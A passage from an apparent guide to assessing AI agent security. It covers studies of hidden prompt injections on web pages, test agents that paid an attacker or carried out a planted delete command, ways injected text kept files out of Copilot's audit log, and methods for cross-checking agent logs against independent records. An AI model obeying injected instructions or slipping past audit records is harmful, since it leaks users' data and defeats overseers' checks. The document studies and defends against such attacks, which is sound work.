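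Few of the injected instructions were attempts at theft. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Most of the text was invisible to human visitors. Of the 8,620 pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injected instruction at that time. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it misses disguised text, most text in other languages, and pages that show the instruction only to AI agents.

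The researchers also tested whether models obeyed the injected instructions by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages in each of four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models were the most susceptible, at 8% when they received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that reveals which parts were hidden, so a retrieval system that does this during ingestion may make its model easier to mislead. The rates for unprocessed pages were much lower, but about a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long. In six runs the model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway, so detection does not prove resistance.

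These models only wrote summaries and had no tools. The results show that text already on the web can change what a model writes, but not that it can make a working agent send money or data.

Google ran a similar search over several monthly versions of a web archive, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. Most were pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to deter AI systems. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total for it, so the increase could represent very few pages.

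Other security companies have described individual campaigns. Palo Alto Networks found a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The company says attackers are actively weaponising injection, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed advertising checker. It rates attacks by the attacker's intent because defenders have little information about which ones succeed.

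Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes fake software documentation containing hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox with 26 models, four of which paid. In a second campaign, a fake site posed as the cryptocurrency service DeBank. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the genuine one, but two did when Zscaler left the genuine one out.

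It is unclear whether any real agent paid for the licence. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that no payment matched the small amount the page requested. A matching payment could have come from a human visitor, since the page offered them the same purchase, and an agent could have paid by card instead. The best evidence would be the tool log of any agent that paid, which only its operator would have.

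### Why few known incidents prove little

A vendor may point out that nobody has ever reported a successful injection against its product. For an attack to become known, the system has to record it, somebody has to notice, an investigator has to trace it to the injected text, and the organisation has to disclose it. The chance that a successful attack becomes known is therefore

*d* = P(recorded) × P(noticed | recorded) × P(traced | noticed) × P(disclosed | traced)

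If each of these were 50%, an invented figure, *d* would be about 6%, and the chance that ten independent successful attacks all remained unknown would be (1 − 0.0625)¹⁰ ≈ 52%. If the log never records the relevant access and no other evidence exists, *d* is zero and a clean history provides no evidence against successful attacks. Customers who checked Copilot's log during the year before the fix could have been in that position without knowing it.

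Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that security teams were already investigating Copilot activity, including prompt injection attempts and unexpected data access. It did not say how many investigations there were, and they may never appear in a public list.

Public lists can also overstate harm. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI. Its entry on the audit defect, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, classifies the defect as an "AI incident" while noting that no direct harm was reported. The explanation for this classification is AI-generated, and some of the entry's assessments of individual articles treat the harm as having happened. SearchLeak also has an entry, although it was a research demonstration. Because a count from such a list mixes flaws, demonstrations and actual losses, an assessor has to read the entries before comparing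 two vendors.

The vendor can make its lack of recorded incidents more informative by measuring how well it detects attacks. It could plant harmless injected instructions, let some succeed against dummy data, and not tell the staff who review the logs. The absence of real cases would be some evidence that the system resists injection if the staff found 18 of 20 and traced each to the right document, but very little if they found only two.

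## What standards and laws ask for

A vendor may also answer an assessor by citing a published standard that its product meets. How much this tells a buyer depends on what each requirement calls for. A requirement may call for a policy document, such as a written rule about who can approve refunds, which the shop could write in an afternoon without changing the assistant. It may instead call for a working control, such as software that blocks an unapproved refund. Some requirements go further and call for operating evidence, such as last year's test reports and decision records.

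### Requirements in force and requirements in draft

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on logs and security only for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment or credit scoring and safety components of regulated products. The shop's refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, though the same software would if a bank used it to assess loan applicants. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

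Companies adopt the other criteria voluntarily, or because a customer or insurer insists. The most detailed is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement has a level, from 1 for every AI system to 3 for systems in places such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

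The same AISVS requirement number can refer to different requirements in different versions. In AISVS 1.0, C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." In the April 2026 draft of the same chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, C9.4.3 required tamper-evident logs. A vendor's report that lists "C9.4.3: pass" could therefore refer to either requirement, and OWASP recommends writing "v1.0-C9.4.3" to avoid this.

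OWASP's Agent Control Standard (ACS) is much less mature. Forkast reports that the security company Zenity developed it, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page describes hooks, points where outside software can inspect an agent's next step and apply a policy to it. Pillar Security, which contributed to the standard, describes version 0.1.0 in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, with hooks for tool calls, memory and knowledge retrieval.

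A product can support these hooks without blocking anything. The ACS roadmap schedules an example agent that supports "deny" and "modify" for version 3, although Zenity already mentioned reference implementations in its May launch announcement. An assessor should ask which version the vendor installed and watch it refuse a call. Microsoft's separate *Agent Control Specification*, which also concerns policy enforcement for agents, has the same abbreviation.

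US government guidance for agents is unfinished. NIST is working on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents, but NIST has published an outline only for its predictive AI overlay. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on agent identity that called for tamper-resistant logs. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, so a vendor can't comply with it.

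Until the overlays appear, an assessor can use SP 800-53 itself. Its control AC-25 requires Anderson's reference monitor, with the same three conditions, but NIST left the control out of all its standard baselines, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without a reference monitor.

### Records of what the system retrieved

AISVS comes closest to requiring records that would trace a strange email back to the planted ticket. In June 2026, *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (Komenda, 2026) moved the standard's logging requirements into chapter 12. Under that numbering, C12.1.9 covers retrieval events, and C12.7.4, a Level 2 requirement, covers tagging documents when they enter the store. Both require working controls. Komenda's summary lists no fields for a retrieval event, so a vendor could argue that a time and a list of passage identifiers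 are enough.

The March 2026 draft of OWASP's logging chapter, *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, also had to balance investigators' needs against customers' privacy. It required operators to log details such as the user, the time and a hash of the input, but not the content of prompts or answers by default. A Level 2 requirement allowed full content only after a security-relevant event, or with the user's consent and a documented legal basis.

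Under that rule, the shop would keep the text of the planted ticket only if a detector noticed it. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, so an operator following the rule would have discarded its text, even though investigators most need the text when detection fails. The input hash helps only if somebody can rebuild the exact input, including every other passage and the shop's instructions. An operator who follows the draft rule could keep the passages in a separate store with restricted access, but should get advice on whether that store counts as a log.

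Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let people monitor the system, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to include retrieved passages. It does prescribe fields for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, where the log must include the reference database and the input that produced a match. Those fields are close to a provenance record, but the Act has no equivalent list for a bank's loan assistant.

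### Records of what the system allowed

AISVS again has the most specific text on tool permission logs. C12.6.5, in the June numbering, covers the agent's identity and scope, the authorisation decision, the parameters and the outcome. The April draft also listed the user who started the run, the policy version and any approvals. That draft put the requirements for log contents and tamper evidence at Level 2, so a vendor could have claimed Level 1 with a log that anyone could edit.

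At Level 1, the same draft required software to block privileged or irreversible actions until a person approved them. At Level 2, the approval prompt had to show all of the action's parameters, and each approval had to be tied to those parameters, expire and work only once. These rules would make entry 2 in the shop's log much stronger evidence, although the team leader could still approve an action without reading the prompt.

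The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explain how to audit companies against its AI Controls Matrix. Control AIS-11, which covers limits on agents, involves all three kinds of evidence. Auditors request a list of the actions each agent may perform, verify that software enforces the limits, and inspect logs for unauthorised actions and unapproved tool calls. They also confirm that the company investigates violations. If an auditor finds no violations in the shop's log, they still have to find out whether the check was on.

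AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, includes logging requirement E015. Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* maps it to Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act and to control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Such a mapping helps a buyer find related requirements, but doesn't show that evidence that meets one will meet another.

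A common log format would make these requirements easier to check. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes one with mandatory fields and a hash chain. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, and submission doesn't imply approval. In the August version, Sharif writes that no standard covers how agents should log their activities. Sharif also writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but that requirement was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal and is not in the final Act.

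The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting standards for the Act when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The drafts include prEN 18229-1 on logging and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, but only after the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Cyber Compliance Watch lists another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, on baseline cyber security for AI. It grew out of a British code of practice, and following it creates no such presumption.

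### How long to keep the logs

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Prediction Guard's *Best EU AI Act compliance tools for enterprise AI programs in 2026* attributes this period to Article 12, but Article 19 sets it for the company that provides the system, and Article 26 sets it for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 also requires that organisation to monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

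Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. In EchoLeak, the most revealing record was in the log of a Teams service that fetched the attacker's address. If a third company had run that service, neither article would have directly required it to keep the log. The bank should therefore list every company that holds relevant logs and put a log retention period in each contract.

Six months can also be too short a retention period for tracing an injected instruction. If the shop deleted each record after exactly six months, the record of ticket 48213's arrival in February would disappear on 12 August, a month before the record of the March run that used it. An investigator who started on 20 August could see that the model had read the passage but not who had filed the ticket. The shop should keep an ingestion record for as long as the text remains in the store, and then for as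 long as it keeps the record of the last run that used the text.

Other criteria do not set a fixed retention period. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends keeping logs for a period "sufficient to support analysis", within legal and contractual limits, and SP 800-53 lets each organisation choose the period. A vendor could satisfy either by keeping logs for thirty days and justifying that choice in writing.

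### How often to test, and what counts as a test

AIUC-1 has the most demanding schedule. Its mandatory requirement D004, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. The tests cover unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the system's intended scope. The "typical evidence" is a third-party report with the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a record of repairs with deadlines. The company must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence.

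This is operating evidence, but it is gathered only four times a year. If the testers visit the shop for one day in every 91, and the nine days when the engineer switched off the check could fall anywhere in that cycle, the chance that a visit catches one of them is 9/91, or about 10%. Decision records would have to cover the rest of the time.

D004's list of evidence also doesn't set a pass mark or a number of attempts. It doesn't specify whether testers should know the policy or send forbidden calls directly to the check, so a report can be clean without recording any refusals.

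The Cloud Security Alliance's control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year. Under its guidelines, auditors should ask whether existing reports, such as SOC 2, included AI risks, and look for attack tests by independent specialists. AIS-05 adds automated tests for prompt injection and for data leaking through the model's output. AIS-09 calls for attack trials "periodically", with evidence that the company acted on the findings. Neither AIS control sets a minimum number of attacks or requires attackers who adapt to the defence.

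A system could pass AIS-15 with weak evidence. The standard calls for mechanisms that let a model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". No current technique guarantees this distinction, so auditors look for signs of an attempt, such as special markers around text, separate message roles, and fields in a structured format. The shop could satisfy an auditor with the kind of markers that the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues got past. Many of the checks also concern what users type, but the planted ticket arrives through a search.

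The alliance's guidelines are stronger on completeness. For AIS-13, which covers isolating tools, auditors obtain an inventory of all tools and plugins and compare it with documentation, permission settings and architecture diagrams before they choose a sample. This could reveal a forgotten email tool that a sample from the vendor's list would miss.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's behaviour. It lists poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, but not prompt injection. The general duty is still broad enough to cover the planted ticket. The article sets no test frequency or success rate, and the meaning of "appropriate" will remain open to argument until standards or courts narrow it.

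### The requirements side by side

The AISVS numbers in this table are as of June 2026, so an assessor should check them against the final text of version 1.0. The last column gives examples of what a lenient assessor might accept.

| Requirement | Matter | What it calls for | Frequency or retention | Weak evidence that might pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS C12.1.9 | Retrieval provenance | Working control | None stated | Passage numbers without text |
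| AISVS C12.6.5 | Tool permission logs | Working control | None stated | One complete sample entry |
| ACS 0.1 | Retrieval, tool calls and enforcement | Working control | None stated | Hooks that observe but never block |
| AIUC-1 D004 | Enforcement and attack tests | Operating evidence | Every three months | A report on a few familiar attacks |
| AICM A&A-02 | Independent assessment | Operating evidence | Every year | A SOC 2 report with one line on AI |
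| AICM AIS-05 and AIS-09 | Attack tests | Working control and operating evidence | Automated tests; trials "periodically" | The same fixed attacks after every update |
| AICM AIS-11 | Tool logs and enforcement | All three kinds | None stated | A log with no violations and no test of the check |
| AICM AIS-15 | Separating instructions from data | Policy document and working control | None stated | Markers around outside text |
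| AI Act, Article 12 | Logs | Working control | Over the system's lifetime | A general event log without verdicts |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Attack resistance | Working control | Throughout the system's life | A low success rate on a public benchmark |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Log retention | Operating evidence | At least six months | Six months of incomplete logs |
| NIST agent overlays | None yet | Nothing yet | None | A claim to be "aligned" with them |

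None of these requirements specifies what a refund desk's policy should forbid, so the shop could receive a favourable finding on every one and still have a rule that lets the assistant email the stranger whose ticket is open.

### Prescribed evidence or measured results

In its inquiry on securing AI agents, NIST asked whether existing frameworks needed additions to cover agents, and it received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that most commenters wanted NIST to extend those frameworks instead of starting a new one. Commenters disagreed about how much NIST should prescribe.

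Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited adaptive attacks that had beaten existing defences. These attack results support requiring such a layer, although Elastic and CrowdStrike have an interest in the requirement because they sell security software.

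Trade associations, including BSA and TechNet, wanted voluntary guidance based on risk. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could exclude small ones. A quarterly test like D004's costs a small vendor a much larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that whichever design NIST chooses will become the default, giving its inventor a lasting advantage. They doubt that calling the guidance voluntary would prevent this, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt NIST's standards.

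Others wanted NIST to focus on measuring results. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Princeton researchers asked for ways to evaluate reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. A vendor could then use any design that met the required level. But by the same calculation as for the shop's 300 tickets, showing that attackers succeed less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no successful attack, and showing less than 0.001% takes about 300,000. Attack tools that reword the same few tricks can't supply that many independent attempts.

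Mark Beard of the assurance firm LRQA argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work. LRQA sells security tests, but an auditor with nothing to sell could make the same point about a policy that nobody uses. The March 2026 *Preface* to AISVS says the standard excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance" and includes only requirements checkable by testing, inspection or audit.

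The objection about lock-in applies much more strongly to rules that prescribe a design than to rules that prescribe records. If a standard required a decision record for every refund request, including refusals, the shop could comply using CaMeL, FIDES or forty lines of its own code. If the standard instead required special markers around retrieved text, the shop would have to keep them even after attackers had learned to get past them. Records also make test results more useful, because a tester who reports no successful attacks can show how many attempts the policy check stopped.

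## Checking the records against one another

A company can keep every record a standard requires without knowing whether the records agree. Suppose its permission log has no entry for a forbidden email being sent. Either no such email was sent, or the log failed to record it. Rereading the log won't settle which, but checking it against the mail server's list of sent messages can.

### Records that could have disagreed

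Two records support each other only if they could have disagreed. If the shop's software writes a weekly report from the permission log, any email request missing from the log will also be missing from the report, so a match between them is not evidence that either is accurate. The mail server makes its own entry whenever it sends a message. Its list could differ from the log, so a match between those two is evidence that both are accurate.

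*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows that records can match even when all of them are missing the same tool call. Two small models each worked through eight accounting cases three times, and the three records of each case matched perfectly. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from all 48 records, and they still matched. Checking that each record named the tools its case required exposed 24 of the deletions. Comparing the records with a separate list of calls, made earlier by the software that ran the tools, exposed all 48. That comparison would have missed any call absent from both the records and the list.

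Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested records that were false from the start. They altered a coding agent's harness so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The harness linked its entries in a hash chain, which verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. A separate process kept a ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's records exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

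Records written separately can still miss the same error. When the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false result. The ledger's list of programs still held the failed test's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 cases. At the shop, faulty software might give the permission log one recipient and the mail tool another, and only the mail server would have the address the message went to.

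### Four checks

If the retrieval records, decision records and email headers all carry the run identifier, an assessor can begin by using a program to match the entries for each run and find any step that has no matching entry. A run can send two emails, so each tool call needs an identifier as well. The logs of OpenClaw, an agent program, contain both identifiers. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a call that appears in those logs but not in the session transcript can suggest that somebody tampered with the transcript. Extra entries may also have an innocent cause. Shaw found 65 calls that were recorded twice when Oathpost's policy check was slow, once by the client after it had stopped waiting and once by the check.

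The assessor next compares the log with the systems the assistant acts on, as Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari did in guardscope. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends working in both directions. The assessor looks for emails on the mail server that have no decision record in the log, to test whether the log is complete, and for permitted emails in the log that the server never sent, to test whether the recorded events happened.

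The policy check applies fixed rules, so the assessor can also recompute a sample of its decisions. Let *a* be the recorded request, *P* the policy version and *s* the facts that the check looked up, such as the address of the customer on the open ticket. The assessor computes

*d*′ = check(*a*, *P*, *s*)

and compares *d*′ with the decision *d* in the log. If they differ, the software may have run another policy version, or the log may have lost an input. If they match, the check applied its rule correctly to the recorded facts. Those facts can be wrong, so the assessor should take the customer's address from the ticketing system.

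Rerunning the model would be a poor substitute for recomputing a decision, because the model may make different tool calls each time. Khatchadourian replayed compliance and data-quality cases three times each on two large models. Final decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequences of tool calls agreed only 45% to 52%.

Many logs don't record enough to recompute a decision. *Faramesh* (2026) calls a decision record complete if a reviewer can use it to repeat the authorisation, and verify that nobody altered it, without access to the agent or any live system. In *Brain API* (2026), reviewers could re-derive ten of ten decisions from such records, while an ordinary log of proposals and verdicts was enough to answer only two of an auditor's six questions. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which concerns agents that develop trading strategies, tested a flat log of 44 runs,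 which recovered 43.2% of the audit evidence and allowed no verified replay. These are small tests of the papers' own formats, but an assessor can similarly try to recompute ten decisions from the shop's log in an afternoon.

The last check is to plant harmless instructions in tickets and see whether the expected entries appear. The assessor puts a unique marker in each planted ticket and writes down in advance which entries should follow. Even a blocked email fails this check if the log has no entry for it. If the model ignores the instruction, the assessor sends the request directly to the policy check. One of the planted instructions should tell the model not to cite the ticket, since a similar request kept files out of Copilot's audit log.

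*Control 1.21 — Adversarial Input Logging*, a practitioner's playbook for financial firms that use Microsoft's AI products, has useful details for such tests. It fixes the set of planted texts by hash so testers can repeat them, and includes harmless requests that resemble injections. It also measures how long audit entries usually take to appear, because Microsoft guarantees no particular time. A tester who checks after ten minutes might report an entry as missing when it would appear an hour later.

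### The helpdesk reconciliation

Suppose the assessor plants 200 tickets in June 2026, each containing an instruction for the assistant to email dummy records to an address the assessor owns. The assessor then has an employee ask one refund question per ticket. The figures in this example are invented.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The assessor | 200 planted tickets |
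| Retrieval records | The search software | The search found the planted ticket in 160 runs |
| Log of the model's replies | The model vendor | No email request in 119 of those runs, one request in each of the other 41 |
| Permission log | The policy check | 40 requests: 38 denied, 2 allowed |
| Mail server log | The company that hosts the shop's email | 3 emails sent |

The permission log is missing one request, and the mail server sent one more email than the log records as permitted. Both discrepancies come from the same run, so there is a gap in the evidence about whether that run's email was permitted.

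The shop's security manager could truthfully report that 197 of 200 attempts (98.5%) were harmless. That figure covers the whole system and includes 40 tickets the search never found and 119 the model ignored. The policy check stopped 38 of the 41 emails the model tried to send (92.7%). Someone with only the permission log would calculate 38 of 40 (95%), because the log omits the one request the check never handled.

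The rule permitted the two emails because of a known flaw. The employee had the planted ticket open, so the assessor counted as the customer. Recomputing both decisions also gives "allow".

The third email's marker leads to planted ticket 137 and from there to run 8137. The vendor's log shows the model's request to send the message, but the permission log has no entry for that run, although its numbering is unbroken and its hash chain verifies. Perhaps the permission check ran but was never logged, or the request bypassed it. Zhao describes a similar constructed case in which a mail gateway shows four emails and the agent's signed log shows only three. In that case a person might also have used the agent's account, so Zhao does not attribute the fourth email to anyone until another record shows who sent it.

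At the shop, the mail server records which password each sender used. The password for this email belongs to "send message", a tool that developers built for a pilot and never removed. The tool contacts the mail server directly, without going through the check. The check denies the recorded request when the assessor submits it, which confirms that the rule would have stopped the email if the request had gone through the check.

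### From live records to a finding

After a test reveals one bypass, the assessor checks how often the old tool sent real email. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, lets auditors examine every item, choose particular items or take a sample, and suggests examining everything where a program can do the work. A program can match emails to decision records, so the assessor matches all 9,400 emails that the assistant's account sent between 2 April and 30 June. Of these, 31 have no decision record, and all 31 were sent with the old tool's password. One is the planted test, and the assessor reads the other 30 and finds ordinary replies to customers.

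Matching shows that a decision exists but not that it was right. To check that, the assessor recomputes 60 decisions chosen at random, along with every decision from the days around a policy change. Mistakes are most likely in the second group, but under the PCAOB's standard auditors can't project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. If all 60 random decisions match, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the whole set are wrong.

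Zhao argues that an assessor should fix four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". NIST's "other than satisfied" combines the last two, and a reader would want to know which applied. The shop's finding might read:

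The records contradict the claim that the policy check approves every email before the assistant sends it. The mail server log, obtained from the hosting company, shows 9,400 emails sent under policy version 14 from 2 April to 30 June 2026, and 31 of them have no policy-check decision in the permission log. An old email tool had its own password and bypassed the check. One of the 31 emails sent out dummy records during a planted test, and the other 30 contained nothing improper. It is unknown what the tool sent before 2 April, because the hosting company had deleted its older logs.

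A single email was enough to contradict this claim, but supporting it would have taken far more evidence. Zhao proves the difference with two hypothetical histories. In one, an agent sends two authorised emails; in the other, it also sends a third without authorisation and omits it from its log. The log is identical in both, so no rule that reads only the log can justify a verdict of "supported", even if hash chains and signatures protect the log. The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real cases.

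### Independent checkers, sealed traces and audit graphs

Several groups published tools for cross-checking records in 2026. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe software that decides whether to allow each change an agent makes to its own goals and writes a receipt for every decision. They also wrote a separate checker that shares none of the decision code. It replayed 867 receipts from 96 constructed cases and reached the same decisions as the original software in every case. It also rejected all 2,692 receipts and records that the researchers had falsified, including 1,631 whose hashes they had recomputed to match the false contents. The checker must therefore have examined the decisions as well as the hashes. Zhu and Wang wrote both programs, however, so if they misunderstood a rule, both may contain the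 mistake.

A sealed trace ties the parts of a record together to help reveal when one has been swapped for a part of another record. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute one hash over a sentence in the agent's answer, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the steps that came before. Their verifier detected 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps they tried.

When Hu and colleagues moved a claim into another run's record, a citation and a separate log exposed the swap 18% of the time. Adding a shared run identifier, which anyone with write access can copy, raised this only to 23%, while the joint seal reached 99%. However, they assume that the software recording the run is trustworthy, and a valid seal doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Their simple word-matching test for support accepted all 16 claims that they had written to fool it.

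An audit graph combines all the records into one searchable structure. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph whose points are tools, stored memories, decisions, actions and the like, with links showing which led to which. A reviewer picks a suspicious point, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then applies a rule to classify the failure. For the shop, the reviewer could start at the March email, follow the links back to ticket 48213, and then search forward for any other run that read the same ticket or a note the assistant saved from it.

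Li and colleagues rebuilt four attacks in OpenClaw. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it to memory and carried it out in a later session, and the graph connected the two sessions. Li and colleagues describe these four cases but give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms, and they knew what they were looking for. They also acknowledge that the graph omits any step the agent's software fails to record. At the shop, the old email tool's actions would be missing until somebody added the mail server's log.

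### An assurance case for the helpdesk

Suppose the shop removes the old tool, writes policy version 15 to forbid sending one customer's records to another, and repeats the tests. The assessor then needs to show how the results bear on the original claim. An assurance case does this by stating the claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step. Developers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, and most of the automated tools that *LLMs as Judges* (2025) discusses are based on this format. Other tools look for defeaters, which are reasons why a step might fail.

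**Claim:** No text in a ticket or wiki page can make the assistant send customer records outside the shop.

If every outgoing message goes through the policy check, the check blocks other people's records, and the check is always on, then the model can't send those records out even if it obeys a planted ticket.

| Step | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every message out passes the check | Tool list from the live system; every email since the repair has a decision record | A way out that isn't email |
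| The check refuses records that belong to anyone but the recipient | Enforcement tests of version 15; recomputed decisions | A tool whose output has no label or the wrong one |
| The check is always on | Weekly planted requests, all denied and logged; a test with the check disconnected | A setting that lets calls through after a fault |

The defeater in the first row weakens the case most. The evidence in that row covers only email, but an image link in a drafted reply could leak customer records without leaving an entry on the mail server. The shop could check its web traffic log for unfamiliar addresses, but that search would probably have missed EchoLeak. Blocking all outside images in the helpdesk window would be better, provided that planted tests confirm the block works. Until then, the evidence supports only a claim about email, and the assessor should say so in the report.

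### Records from the party under assessment

The shop has a reason to want a good result, and it holds most of the evidence. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that a trace without protection against tampering is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also have gaps when nobody is dishonest. When Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of the coding agent SWE-agent, it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection in 19 of 28 runs.

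Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked people and models to spot the altered copies. Panels of three people identified 37% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The best model identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should test whether a company's own information is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. When outside information reaches them through the company, they must also find out whether the company changed it. The assessor in the example got the mail server's log from the hosting company because, if the shop had exported it to a spreadsheet, somebody could have deleted 31 rows. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* would update the definition of audit evidence in the international standards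 to suit digital records.

The model vendor's records can provide another outside check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs and found that they matched the team's own ledger. An operator who rewrote the ledger couldn't have changed those copies. The shop would need to request copies of its own calls before the vendor's retention period ends.

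Independence also matters in choosing who runs the tests. Under the playbook for Microsoft's products, an administrator of the agent under test can't run the checks alone, and a second person must sign if the roles overlap. If an organization is too small for that, the assessor can at least choose the planted texts and keep them secret until the test is over.

### When evidence expires

The June finding remains evidence about the assistant as it was in June, but whether it still describes the assistant in December depends on what the shop has changed since then.

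| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Attack trials; the share of planted tickets the model obeys | Tests that send requests straight to the policy check |
| New policy version | Enforcement tests; the assurance case's second step | Retrieval results |
| Rebuilt index or new document source | Retrieval results; checks of source records and labels | Tests that send requests straight to the policy check |
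| New tool or password | The tool list; the comparison with outside logs | Tests of the other tools, if their settings are the same |

An assessor who discarded everything after every change would never finish. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) examined the same problem for human approvals, which can go stale if the facts change before the agent acts. One version of its software cancelled an approval when anything in the recorded state changed, and another did so only when the change was relevant to the decision. Both caught all 15 stale approvals in a set of constructed cases, but the first also cancelled one approval unnecessarily in that set and five more in a second set. The shop could similarly list the versions and settings each test result depends on, and repeat the test when one of them changes.

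Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge, such as when a vendor updates a model but keeps its name. Setting renewal dates for test results helps guard against these changes. Under the playbook, most test results for a company-wide agent are due for renewal after 35 days, and a monitoring program reports them as stale a week later.
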